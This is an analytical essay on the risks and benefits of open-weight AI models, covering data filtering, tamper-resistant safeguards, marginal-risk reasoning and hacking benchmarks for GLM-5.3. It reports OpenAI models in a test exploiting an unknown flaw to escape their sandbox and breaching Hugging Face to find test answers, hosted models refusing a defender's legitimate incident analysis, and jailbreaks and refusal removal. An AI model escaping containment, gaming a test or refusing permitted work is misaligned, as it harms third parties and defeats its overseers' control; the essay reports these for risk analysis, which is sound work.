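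O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false biology. They had a language model rewrite the threat-related documents with errors, then added the rewritten versions to the last phase of training. This worked no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that even false texts about biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better on multiple-choice questions.

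Methods applied after training have done poorly in later tests. Casper and colleagues write that inventors of such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but when other researchers attack them, the best result is resistance to several hundred steps. The gap is smaller than it looks, because a step usually uses several examples. At 16 examples per step, as in *Deep Ignorance*, 300 steps use 4,800 examples. Still, several hundred steps is a short training run, and AISI says that current methods of this kind can be undone in minutes with dozens of examples.

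Defences probably do worse in outside tests because their inventors train against a narrow set of attacks. A defence that looked strong can fail when someone else uses different data or changes the size of each training adjustment. The 10,000-step result for data filtering deserves the same caution, since the people who built those models also attacked them. AISI's statement that filtering is over ten times more effective is based on the same study, in which its own staff took part.

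### Can developers separate dangerous knowledge from general ability?

Filtering is attractive only if a developer can remove a model's dangerous knowledge without making the model worse at everything else. Thinking Machines, an American company that publishes open-weight models called Inkling, hopes this is possible. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company hypothesises that some dangerous abilities depend on specific training material that a developer could leave out, contrary to the common assumption that such abilities appear on their own as models become more intelligent. The company has a commercial reason to hope so, because it also runs Tinker, a paid fine-tuning service.

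Biology is its main example. Much of what a biologist needs to know, such as which reagent works and under what conditions, comes from experiments and can't be reliably worked out by reasoning. A model learns such facts from particular documents, so removing those documents from the training data should remove the facts, while the model can still write code or translate French.

O'Brien and colleagues similarly distinguish knowledge from propensities, which are tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. Other teams that filtered toxic text out of training data found that their models were sometimes easier to manipulate afterwards. A model can be rude without having trained on rare documents, and it may need abusive text in its training data to recognise and avoid abuse. Data filtering therefore can't replace refusal training for harms that require no special knowledge,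 such as harassment.

The evidence from biology is also mixed. Casper and colleagues report that an attempt to filter the data for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss was ineffective, and they suspect that implementation details matter. Developers rarely disclose how much they filtered, so outsiders cannot easily tell why some attempts succeed and others fail. Filtering also seems to work better on a whole field than on a niche topic within it, so a filter broad enough to work will probably remove material that vaccine researchers need.

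Thinking Machines cautions that a capable model might work out what the filter removed by reasoning from what was left, and that the line between dangerous and ordinary technical knowledge may be too blurry for a filter to separate them. The company calls the matter an open research question. The first problem becomes more likely as models become more capable, so success at 6.9 billion parameters is weak evidence that filtering would work on a near-frontier model.

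Hacking is a harder case. A programmer finds a security flaw by reading code, working out what it does, and looking for inputs that make it misbehave. Debugging requires the same skill, and so does repairing a flaw before someone exploits it. A developer could remove hacking manuals from the training data but could hardly remove programming, which is one of the main uses of these models.

CAISI's measurements are consistent with this. It tested how well models could rewrite a program in another programming language, an ordinary software task, and how far they got in building exploits. For the American models, it switched off the filters that run outside the model to keep them from blocking the attempts.

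| Model | Rewriting programs (hidden tests passed) | Building exploits (ExploitBench score) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 41.7% | 21.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 60.7% | 38.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.0% | 40.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 80.1% | 57.2% |

The four models rank in the same order on both tests, but that is a small sample, and stronger models tend to be better at most things. The gaps between models also differ between the tests. GPT-5.5 was 17 points ahead of Opus 4.8 at rewriting programs but less than 3 points ahead at building exploits. We can't tell from the table whether a developer who tried could produce a model with a high score in the first column and a low one in the second.

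There are hints that specific training matters in hacking too. Z.ai had GLM-5.3 practise finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A developer could choose to leave out this training. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Kimi K3, Moonshot's open-weight model, did not run code of its choice on the target in any of 41 ExploitBench tasks, whereas the most capable closed models averaged 20 successes with their safeguards off. This would be good evidence that hacking skill can be separated from ordinary programming skill if Kimi K3 programmed as well as those closed models, but ExploitBench doesn't measure ordinary programming.

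Leaving hacking practice out of a model's training would also be a weaker safeguard than leaving out biological facts. A model can practise hacking on a computer, where it is immediately clear whether an attack worked. Someone with the weights and enough computing power could add that training later, without a laboratory or a collection of secret documents.

Irregular's tests show another difficulty. When GLM-5.3 searched for flaws that the testers had planted in open-source software, code it had memorized in training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs they examined. So knowledge from documents helps with hacking, but the documents are ordinary public code that a programming model needs to train on.

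### What researchers still have to solve

Casper and colleagues list 16 open problems in managing the risks of open-weight models. Several concern scale. Training-data filters have to work on images and many languages as well as English text, and nobody knows whether larger models, which learn more from each document, need stricter filtering. A developer may discover a filtering mistake only at the end of training and have to start again.

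Merging, compression and distillation can also weaken safeguards, but researchers have not yet seriously tested them against the methods designed to resist tampering. No known protection against text supplied to the model survives fine-tuning.

A developer could avoid some of these problems by keeping part of the model private. In a split deployment, users run some of a model's layers on their own machines and the developer runs the rest, so nobody can use the complete model without the developer's cooperation. This makes the model slower, since the two parts must exchange data for every token, and attackers can reconstruct the hidden part if it is small. A split deployment is also not an open-weight release in the usual sense, though Casper and colleagues treat it as a possible stage on the way to one.

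They think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make the work too burdensome for most attackers. That aim is harder to reach with open weights than the effort required for a single attack suggests. If one skilled group spends months collecting the data and restores what a filter removed, it can publish the result as a derivative, which others can download instead of repeating the work.

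## How much does a release add to the risk of misuse?

People can strip the refusals from any popular open-weight model, but this does damage only if the model then helps them do something they could not otherwise do. In biology, the only randomised trial found that mid-2025 models gave novices no clear benefit, and nobody seems to have repeated it with stronger models. The evidence on hacking is more worrying, because the best open-weight models are about four months behind the best American ones, and GLM-5.3 can build attacks that earlier downloadable models could not. There are still few recorded attacks using open-weight models, though people who run a model privately leave little evidence of its use.

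### Four premises

The argument against publishing a capable model depends on all four of these premises: the model can do serious harm, its safeguards will not hold, nobody can monitor or recall it, and defences will not adapt in time. A model that is useless to criminals would not need safeguards against them, and a capable model without safeguards would do limited damage if defenders could quickly fix whatever it was used to attack.

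The premise about safeguards is well supported for current models, since people can remove refusals cheaply.

The premise about monitoring is true of a copy on a private machine, but a large model is expensive to run privately. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* points out that GLM-5.3 needs enormous computing power to run at a workable speed. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by Z.ai and the AI safety organisation Concordia AI, concludes that well-resourced groups therefore account for most of the danger from the largest open-weight models. Other people would have to use a hosting company, which could watch for misuse.

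Someone can get around this barrier by renting processors by the hour from a company that knows the customer's name but doesn't normally look at what the customer's programs do. Smaller versions, such as GLM-5.3-Flash, also lower the barrier because they need less hardware.

The other two premises, about serious harm and about defences, are harder to judge because they depend on what attackers and defenders could already do.

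### What marginal risk means

The marginal risk of a release is the difference between the expected harm with it and without it:

marginal risk = E[harm | release] − E[harm | no release]

For one kind of attack, the expected harm in a year is the number of attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the damage from each success. Suppose that without the release criminals make 1,000 attempts, 5% succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000, for an expected harm of $10 million. If the release leads to 1,200 attempts and a success rate of 6%, the expected harm rises to $14.4 million, so the marginal risk, meaning the harm the release adds, is $4.4 million a year. But if defenders use the same model to fix their systems and only 4% of the 1,200 attempts succeed, the expected harm is $9.6 million and the marginal risk is slightly negative.

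Laboratory tests of a model mainly help estimate the chance that an attempt at misuse will succeed. They give little information about how many people will try, or how many of those people lacked only what the model provides.

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out a six-step framework for making this comparison. The analyst first identifies the threat by saying who would attack whom and how, for example a criminal gang sending scam emails tailored to each victim. The next two steps are to establish how much of this harm already happens without open models, and how well existing defences such as spam filters deal with it. Fourth, the analyst looks for evidence of what open models add. The fifth step is to assess how easily defenders could cope with the addition. For example, a scam email has to get past the filter whether a person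 or a model wrote it. Finally, the analyst states the uncertainties and assumptions, so that a reader who disagrees can see where.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to earlier studies of misuse and found that the studies had covered different steps, so researchers who seemed to disagree were often answering different questions. They tentatively judged the marginal risk to be low for automated searches for software flaws. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image generators had made such images much easier to produce and defences were weak. The judgement about software flaws was reasonable for the models of early 2024, but GLM-5.3 can do far more than those models could. The paper's co-authors included Stella Biderman of EleutherAI and employees of Meta and Hugging Face, three organisations that publish or host open models.

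### Why the baseline decides the answer

The baseline is what the analyst assumes people would use if the developer did not publish the model. Depending on that assumption, the same release, such as that of GLM-5.3, can look dangerous or almost harmless.

| Baseline | What the comparison measures | Result for GLM-5.3 in hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Web search and ordinary tools | What language models add at all | Large, since the model can write, run and repair attack code itself |
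| Earlier open-weight models | What this release adds to the free downloads | Some attacks that the earlier ones never managed |
| Best closed models | Whether the release goes beyond the frontier | No, American models remain ahead |

Comparing an open release with closed models can understate or overstate the added risk. Some of the American models that outperform GLM-5.3 are available only to vetted users, as Kumari notes, so they don't help a criminal who can't get an account. Others are on general sale but refuse many harmful requests. However, criminals do misuse hosted models until the provider catches them, so they have some help even without an open release.

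By the definition of marginal risk, the right baseline is in principle everything a particular attacker could get without the release, including what other developers are about to publish. If a rival would publish an equally capable model three months later, holding this one back prevents only three months of additional harm. Developers like this argument, and EleutherAI used a version of it for GPT-3. Its weakness is that the rival can make the same argument about the next developer, and then everybody publishes.

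Z.ai has an interest in the choice too. Tse and colleagues say that a model adds minimal risk if it only replicates abilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. They reserve the most intensive scrutiny for open models that surpass the best closed ones, which no Z.ai model has done. But they also say that open-weight models should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than closed ones, which does not favour Z.ai.

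### How small additions accumulate

Suppose each new model adds 5% to the risk, measured against the model before it. Every developer in the sequence can truthfully report a small addition. But each 5% applies to a total that the previous releases have already raised, so after n releases the risk is

Rₙ = R₀ × 1.05ⁿ

where R₀ is the risk at the start. After ten releases it is 1.05¹⁰, or about 1.63 times R₀, an increase of 63%. After fifteen it has more than doubled. No single report would contain either figure, because each developer resets the baseline to include everything that came before.

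Tse and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend that developers periodically review whether the accumulated change calls for a different threshold. A simple version would be to measure every release against a fixed date as well as against the latest model. The drawback of a fixed date is that the tenth developer would appear responsible for risk that nine others created. Developers can therefore use the comparison with the latest model to see what their own decision changes, while governments can use the fixed date to track the total change across all releases.

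The calculation also assumes that defences do not improve. If defenders cut the remaining risk by 5% after each release, each round multiplies the risk by 1.05 × 0.95, or 0.9975, and after ten rounds it is about 2% below where it started. Whether risk accumulates therefore depends on whether releases add to it faster than defences reduce it.

### Biology

Most fears about biological misuse concern people with some education but no laboratory training, who might follow a model's instructions to do work that used to require an expert. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this fear in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either language models or the internet alone for laboratory tasks that resembled work someone could misuse. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with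 6.6% in the internet group.

That is four people against five, so the trial found no sign that models helped novices through the whole sequence. But the counts are so small that, by a standard calculation, they are compatible with models cutting the completion rate by more than three-quarters or nearly tripling it. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, and the trial's pooled estimate put its success rate on a typical task at 1.4 times the internet group's, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. So a modest benefit is more likely than none, and a large one is possible.

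The trial is strong evidence against using a model's exam results to measure how dangerous it is. Models already scored well on written biology tests by mid-2025, yet nearly everyone in both groups failed to finish. Much laboratory work depends on manual skill and on noticing when something has gone wrong, and a chatbot can't do either for the person at the bench.

Among other things, Hong's study leaves unknown what effect stronger models would have. In its report on GLM-5.2, CAISI judged the model's overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, so a model that anyone can download is probably more capable than the ones Hong's volunteers used. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Claude Mythos Preview 92.9%, a difference within the margin of error. Both scores are close to the maximum, so the test may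 hide differences between the models. On olympiad-style science problems the gap was wider, with GLM-5.2 at 74.5% and Mythos Preview at 83.0%.

The trial also doesn't show how useful models are to people with laboratory training, who would need less help with the manual work and might make better use of the advice. Its baseline was the internet, so it measured what models add to web search, not what an open-weight model adds for someone who can already use a hosted one. GLM-5.2's greater willingness to answer sensitive biology questions doesn't settle this either, because CAISI didn't check whether its answers were correct.

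### How far open models trail in hacking

Researchers can measure hacking ability more directly, because a model can carry out the whole task on a computer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. A data analyst with little knowledge of security could do the easiest tasks, while the hardest would normally require an expert with at least ten years' experience. AISI then matched each open-weight model with the closed model that had the most similar results and counted the months between their release dates.

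It also ran the models on a simulated company network of about 20 computers, where an attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models of January to September 2025 | Internal tests | Not stated | 6 to 10 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 |
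| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |

The gap between open and closed models has therefore narrowed from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. CAISI reached a similar result for GLM-5.2 using different tests, and placed the model's hacking ability close to Opus 4.6's. AISI considers the results on simulated networks weaker evidence than those on short tasks, because it has fewer networks than tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the networks than its short-task score would suggest. AISI couldn't tell whether models got stuck because they lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or lost track of a long plan.

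The same lag in months can mean a small or large difference in ability. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI has recorded, and just after such a jump even a model four months behind is much weaker. On a set of difficult hacking puzzles run by CAISI, GLM-5.2 scored 39.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 70.5%. AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump.

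Within weeks, another Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, had gone further than GLM-5.2. It completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It completed the entire attack in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company network on its own if someone directed it to and had already gained entry. Real companies are usually harder targets than the simulated network, which had no staff or software defending it, imposed no penalty for setting off alarms, and had been built with a route to the goal.

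Open-weight models are also cheap. A full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at their developers' advertised prices. Security researchers quoted in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) worried about the combination of falling cost and rising ability. But the advertised prices are for hosted use, where the host can see what customers are doing. An attacker who wants privacy has to pay for hardware, and would probably lose much of the saving unless the hardware was in use most of the time.

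### The tests of GLM-5.3

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Kumari reports that CAISI, in an assessment published on 17 September, called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and estimated that it was about four months behind the American frontier on a combination of benchmarks. AISI had measured about the same gap for GLM-5.2 on short tasks, but the frontier had since moved, and a four-month lag now included the April jump.

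Twelve days later, Anthropic published its own tests in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which compared the model with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had released Mythos Preview only to selected defenders because it could build complete attacks. On ExploitBench, the test based on flaws in Chrome, GLM-5.3 produced a full exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), a difference that could be due to chance. The benchmark contains 41 flaws, so each model probably made ten attempts per flaw, and a few easy flaws may account for many of the successes.

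On Anthropic's 100-task benchmark, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%. Tom's Hardware reports that Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored zero on this measure, and Kumari reports the same for GLM-5.2. So releasing GLM-5.3 added some capability beyond the open-weight models people already had, though it still failed to take full control in most tasks.

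Anthropic's researchers also worked alongside the models. With less than an hour of a researcher's attention over a day, GLM-5.3 found unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into a working attack. GLM-5.3-Flash built a working attack from two flaws that were already public, which took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of computation, and cost $20.40. Because the researchers were experienced and knew which targets were promising, these cases don't show what a novice would achieve with the models.

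In simulated misuse, the model refused a direct malicious request, but simple techniques got it to cooperate in 64% to 100% of cases. The 100% came from a copy whose refusals Anthropic had removed. Fasano and colleagues report that the same attacks did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. This comparison is partly between two ways of releasing a model, because nobody outside Anthropic can alter Claude's weights.

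Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings. It sells access to closed models, competes with cheaper open ones and, according to Tom's Hardware, is considering a stock market listing. It wants governments to test capable models and developers to put safeguards around them, and such rules would be harder on companies that give their weights away. Its choice of comparison also makes the gap look small, because Mythos Preview dates from April and a model four months behind would be expected to match it in August.

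Still, other evidence supports Anthropic's account of what GLM-5.3 can do. CAISI, which does not sell models, reached broadly the same view, and anyone with enough hardware can repeat the tests of GLM-5.3. Outsiders can't do the same for Mythos Preview. Z.ai itself advertises the model's skill. It said that on ExploitBench only Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher among the models it had tested, as Axios reports. (Z.ai's model card, *glm 5.3*, describes a score that gives credit for partial progress, so it isn't comparable with Anthropic's count of full exploits.)

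American models remain ahead on tests of longer attacks. GLM-5.3 completed three of the security company Irregular's 13 scenarios at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate, non-identical assessment, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Help Net Security reports that Irregular had seen closed models go through the same progression, beginning with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. GLM-5.3 reached the start of it about eight months later, twice the lag CAISI estimated. The tests may explain the difference, since a multi-stage attack requires more sustained planning than a single exploit, and AISI had also found a longer lag on its simulated network.

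Z.ai does not seem to have published a reply to Anthropic, and it did not immediately respond when journalists asked about Irregular's results. When Z.ai announced the model in August, it argued that "an open world cannot have only open attack surfaces" and said that its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws. It also acknowledged that it would have no control over how people modified or used the weights. Neither company disputes that the model is good at hacking, but they differ over whether attackers or defenders gain more from having it, which benchmark scores can't settle.

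### Which attackers does it help?

Before GLM-5.3 came out, the security researcher Joshua Saxe argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that weaker models already mattered more than the strongest closed ones. He says no single task holds back most of the criminal economy. A private assistant that helps with many tasks could change that economy by letting a few people manage teams of hacking agents through a break-in and its aftermath. If he is right, scores for building exploits are a poor measure of the danger, because criminals rarely need the most difficult exploits and instead get in through stolen passwords and old flaws that nobody has fixed.

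Saxe's argument raises the estimated risk of GLM-5.2 and lowers that of its successor. If what criminals lacked was an assistant as capable as GLM-5.2, they have had one since June, and GLM-5.3's improved exploits add less than Anthropic's comparison suggests. The opposite would hold for a government agency, which has skilled staff and may well want to save their time on those difficult exploits. But a government could build or steal a model, so it could do more without the release.

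Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that researchers can already find many of the same bugs without models like Mythos. One security company, Aisle, claimed that its own system outperformed Mythos in several tests. Aisle sells that system, so the claim needs independent confirmation. If the claim is true, it weakens the case that a single model release adds much to the risk of misuse, since some skilled attackers could build similar tools.

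### Recorded misuse

There is little public evidence of harm done with open-weight language models. In July 2023 the security firm SlashNext described WormGPT, a chatbot advertised to criminals. It was reportedly built on EleutherAI's GPT-J. SlashNext got it to write a persuasive email pressing an account manager to pay a fake invoice. Cato Networks, another security firm, reported in 2025 that newer products under the same name used Mistral's Mixtral and, in one case, xAI's hosted Grok. These reports show that people sold such tools, but not how much money anyone lost to them.

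In August 2026, researchers at the company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios. This case is more serious, but it is weak evidence about open weights in particular because the report doesn't name the model. An agent is a program that sends requests to a model and acts on the answers, and an open-source agent can also use a closed model.

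More detailed accounts of misuse come from hosted models. Anthropic has documented criminals and spies using Claude to carry out much of an attack, and Saxe uses those cases to illustrate what others could now do privately. Anthropic knows about its cases because the requests passed through its computers, but no provider has a log when someone runs a model privately. The record therefore doesn't show that criminals prefer closed models. Investigators may recover the malicious program from the victim's machine, but the code usually doesn't show whether a model wrote it, or which one. Users can also remove any watermark, as Tse and colleagues point out, and download counts don't reveal anyone's purpose.

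Unequal detection rates could greatly distort the count of misuse cases. Suppose providers detect half of the misuse on their services, while investigators identify one in a hundred cases on private hardware. A record of 50 hosted cases and 5 private ones would then reflect 100 hosted cases and 500 private ones. Nobody knows the real detection rates, so the record can't support either side's estimate, whether it assumes a large amount of hidden misuse or none.

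Indirect evidence could narrow the range. Tse and colleagues suggest watching how people abuse comparable hosted models, tracking modified copies on public sites, and sharing incident reports. Victims and their insurers also notice successful attacks whatever the cause, so a very large increase would show up in the total number of attacks even if nobody could identify the models responsible. A moderate increase might not, because closed models, better criminal organisation and ordinary changes in the number of targets would also affect that total.

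### Will defences adapt in time?

The lag between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare. AISI describes it as a period when people with access to the best closed systems can act before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. Anthropic tried to use this time by giving trusted defenders early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues say the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. GLM-5.3 arrived about four months after the project began.

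After a flaw is found, someone has to write a fix, and then everyone who runs the software has to install it. The cheap attack that GLM-5.3-Flash built used flaws that were already public, so presumably only people who hadn't updated were exposed. Models like this shorten the time between the announcement of a flaw and a working attack on it, as do closed models and skilled people. That hurts organisations that take weeks to update, such as hospitals with old equipment.

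A commentary in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, argues that governments should prepare for a world in which everybody has a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. It calls the attempt to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and recommends putting more effort into securing government and private systems. The advice about defence is sound whether or not anyone restricts releases, because closed models will keep improving too. But it doesn't follow that restrictions are pointless, since a delay of several months is worth having if defenders use it. GLM-5.3 is also still far too large for an ordinary desktop computer.

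Adapting is also easier with software, because a fix can reach millions of machines within days. Defences against a biological attack take much longer to build. One defence that Tse and colleagues mention is a requirement that companies selling synthetic DNA check what their customers order. It would apply to every buyer, whichever model they had used, and could be in place before a model capable of helping novices is available for download.

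## What does open access give that hosted access does not?

Open weights give people more control over a language model than hosted access does. People who have the weights can study the model's internals, use it for work that a hosted model's filters would block, keep their data on their own machines, and keep using the model after its developer withdraws it. Most users don't need the weights, because a hosted model will answer the same questions. A developer could give trusted outsiders much of this control without publishing anything, but it could also withdraw that access. Supporters of open weights also claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, but nobody has shown this yet.

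### Research that needs the weights

Researchers studying how a model computes an answer have to read, and often change, the numbers passing between its layers. Ordinary hosted access allows neither. Bosco and Srinivasan had to alter Falcon Mamba's internal activity to find out what controls its refusals, and Fogel and colleagues had to restore part of their altered model to confirm where the backdoor was. With prompts alone, they would have seen that these models refused or misbehaved, but not which part was responsible.

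Swissinfo's *Switzerland’s open AI model could help guard the web* mentions AISI's finding that open models with their safeguards removed gave substantially more help with criminal activity than models with safeguards in place. This finding also depended on altering models, and outsiders can't remove a closed model's safeguards to make the same comparison.

In principle, vetted access could have produced all these results. A developer can let researchers record or alter a model's internal activity on its own computers and send back only the measurements. But Bosco and Srinivasan worked on models from several developers, and each developer would have had to build such a service and approve the study. Any of them might have turned the study down, since the paper also explains how to remove a model's refusals.

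Vetted access is better than open weights when the developer holds the evidence. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study dangerous behaviour in AI systems, to assess what the models had done. The weights alone would not have shown what happened during the incident. OpenAI (2026) promised that both groups would publish the terms of their work along with their findings.

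Other research needs only a model that accepts prompts. The Next Web reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of request, in the closed models Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their developers can respond by patching the version everyone uses, which nobody can do for downloaded copies.

The research case for open weights is therefore good, but research doesn't always require the most capable model. Much of the work on refusals used models with a few billion parameters. EleutherAI argues that some abilities appear only in larger models, which is a reason to publish those too, though the same abilities may make them more dangerous.

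### How Hugging Face came to use GLM-5.2

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. It had reduced their refusals and left off its usual filters to see their full ability. The models had no direct internet access, but they could install software through a program called Artifactory. They found a previously unknown flaw in it, reached a machine with an internet connection, and identified Hugging Face as a possible source of the test's answers.

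The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). The models used a malicious dataset to run their code on Hugging Face's machines, then collected passwords and access keys and spread to several internal clusters.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions after an intrusion. The company first tried hosted models, but their filters blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands and malicious code. Forlini reports that these were Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which "refused a large part of that work". Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Because the model ran locally, the analysis did not send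 the access keys mentioned in the log outside the company.

The episode shows that a hosted model's safeguards can block an honest defender during an emergency, and that the most useful model may not be the strongest available. CAISI rated GLM-5.2's hacking ability as similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was already five months old.

The incident does not show that Hugging Face needed open weights. Anthropic already had a vetting programme in July through which security professionals could get looser safeguards on Opus and Sonnet. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its own programme only afterwards. If Hugging Face had enrolled in either programme beforehand, a hosted model might have done the work. The table uses the terms in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which the company revised in October.

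| | Ordinary hosted model | Anthropic's vetted access for defenders | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing real attack code | Filters may block it | Allowed, though some wrongful blocks remain | Depends on the model's own refusals |
| Before starting | An account | Identity check, with a decision in about two days | Enough hardware, and someone to set it up |
| Data | Goes to the provider | Anthropic retains it, with some exceptions | Stays with whoever runs the model |
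| Who can end access | The provider | Anthropic, if it sees a breach of its policies | Whoever controls the machines |

Two days is too long to wait during a break-in, but a company can apply in advance, just as it would have to install an open-weight model in advance. The larger differences are in the last two rows.

Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, whose business is built around open models, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that open source was the fastest way to give every defender what attackers already had. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks Delangue overstates how much one such success can help defenders. A single case can't settle this, because it doesn't show how many attackers the same model helps.

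David Sacks, who has advised the Trump administration on AI, concluded that American companies should not restrict their models on tasks that Chinese models perform without difficulty. This supports loosening the filters on hosted models, which a company can do without publishing any weights.

In *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, Sherman (2026) makes the more limited argument that if American companies had not been allowed to use Chinese models, Hugging Face would have had only the models that refused. He accepts that Chinese models could contain backdoors, and wants working security specialists to design tests that show which models help defenders in practice.

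The attack in this case came from closed models, which undermines the idea that keeping weights private is enough to make a model safe. Andrei Kucharavy, the security lead for the Swiss open model Apertus, told Swissinfo that the main problem was the lack of supervision of the leading laboratories. But OpenAI could deactivate and encrypt the unreleased model involved, which it could not have done to copies on other people's computers.

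### Privacy, cost and continuity

Running a model locally protects privacy better than a provider's promise not to keep data, because the provider never receives the data. Nino Antulov-Fantulin of ETH Zurich told Swissinfo that Swiss financial institutions are afraid of sending sensitive information to distant servers and want to control where a model runs. But a company that uses an open-weight model through a hosting firm still sends its data to an outsider, just as it would with Claude.

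Running the model locally does not make the whole system private. The computer scientist James Landay warns in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that users might not know whether an opaque model sends their data home. Weights are only numbers, so any network connection has to come from the program that runs them. The risk is greater if that program gives the model access to the web, so a careful company would block outgoing connections it doesn't need. With a hosted model, the provider does much of this work.

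Most of the evidence on cost comes from companies describing their own savings. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports that the online bank Revolut moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models and says its coding costs fell by 90%. In a survey by the consulting firm Capgemini, nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies planned to use more of these cheaper models over the next year.

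Running the model locally doesn't always bring such savings. Suppose a company rents a server with eight graphics processors at $4 an hour each, or about $23,000 a month. If a hosting firm charges $3 per million tokens for the same model, the server is cheaper only above 7.7 billion tokens a month, or nearly 3,000 a second around the clock. A smaller user would pay less for a hosted copy. That user would still benefit from open weights, because several hosts can offer the same model and compete on price, but would give up the privacy of local use.

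The clearest advantage of open weights is continuity of access. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic announced that the US government had ordered it to stop any foreign national from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. DIGIT reports that Anthropic said it could comply only by suspending both models for all customers, days after their release. The government had received reports of a way around Fable's safeguards against hacking. Security chiefs and researchers objected that the order hurt defenders more than attackers, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). An executive quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* warned that blunt restrictions could slow patching and split teams that depend on foreign staff.

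Nobody could have switched off a downloaded model this way. A government could still forbid companies to use one, and law-abiding companies would have to stop even though their copies still worked. Users are also only assured of keeping the version they have, which falls further behind each month if its developer stops publishing.

### Who decides what AI may do?

Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power, according to a summary of an MIT Technology Review article in *Media Monitor* (2026). Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, makes the argument at greater length in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026). He accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, but objects that a handful of companies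 are coming to decide, in the name of safety, who may work at the frontier and which research they may do. Databricks later signed the July letter in favour of open weights.

A company that hosts a model can cut off its customers. Tunguz, a venture investor, writes that OpenAI cut off the programming tool Cursor on 12 November, after SpaceX bought Cursor. OpenAI cited earlier breaches of contract, which may be a fair reason, but Cursor could not have kept OpenAI's models running on its own.

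Critics can reply that publishing weights does little to spread this power, because few organisations can afford to train or even run the largest models. Using a model also doesn't enable anyone to build the next one. The companies that publish weights keep that ability, and Nvidia supplies most of the chips.

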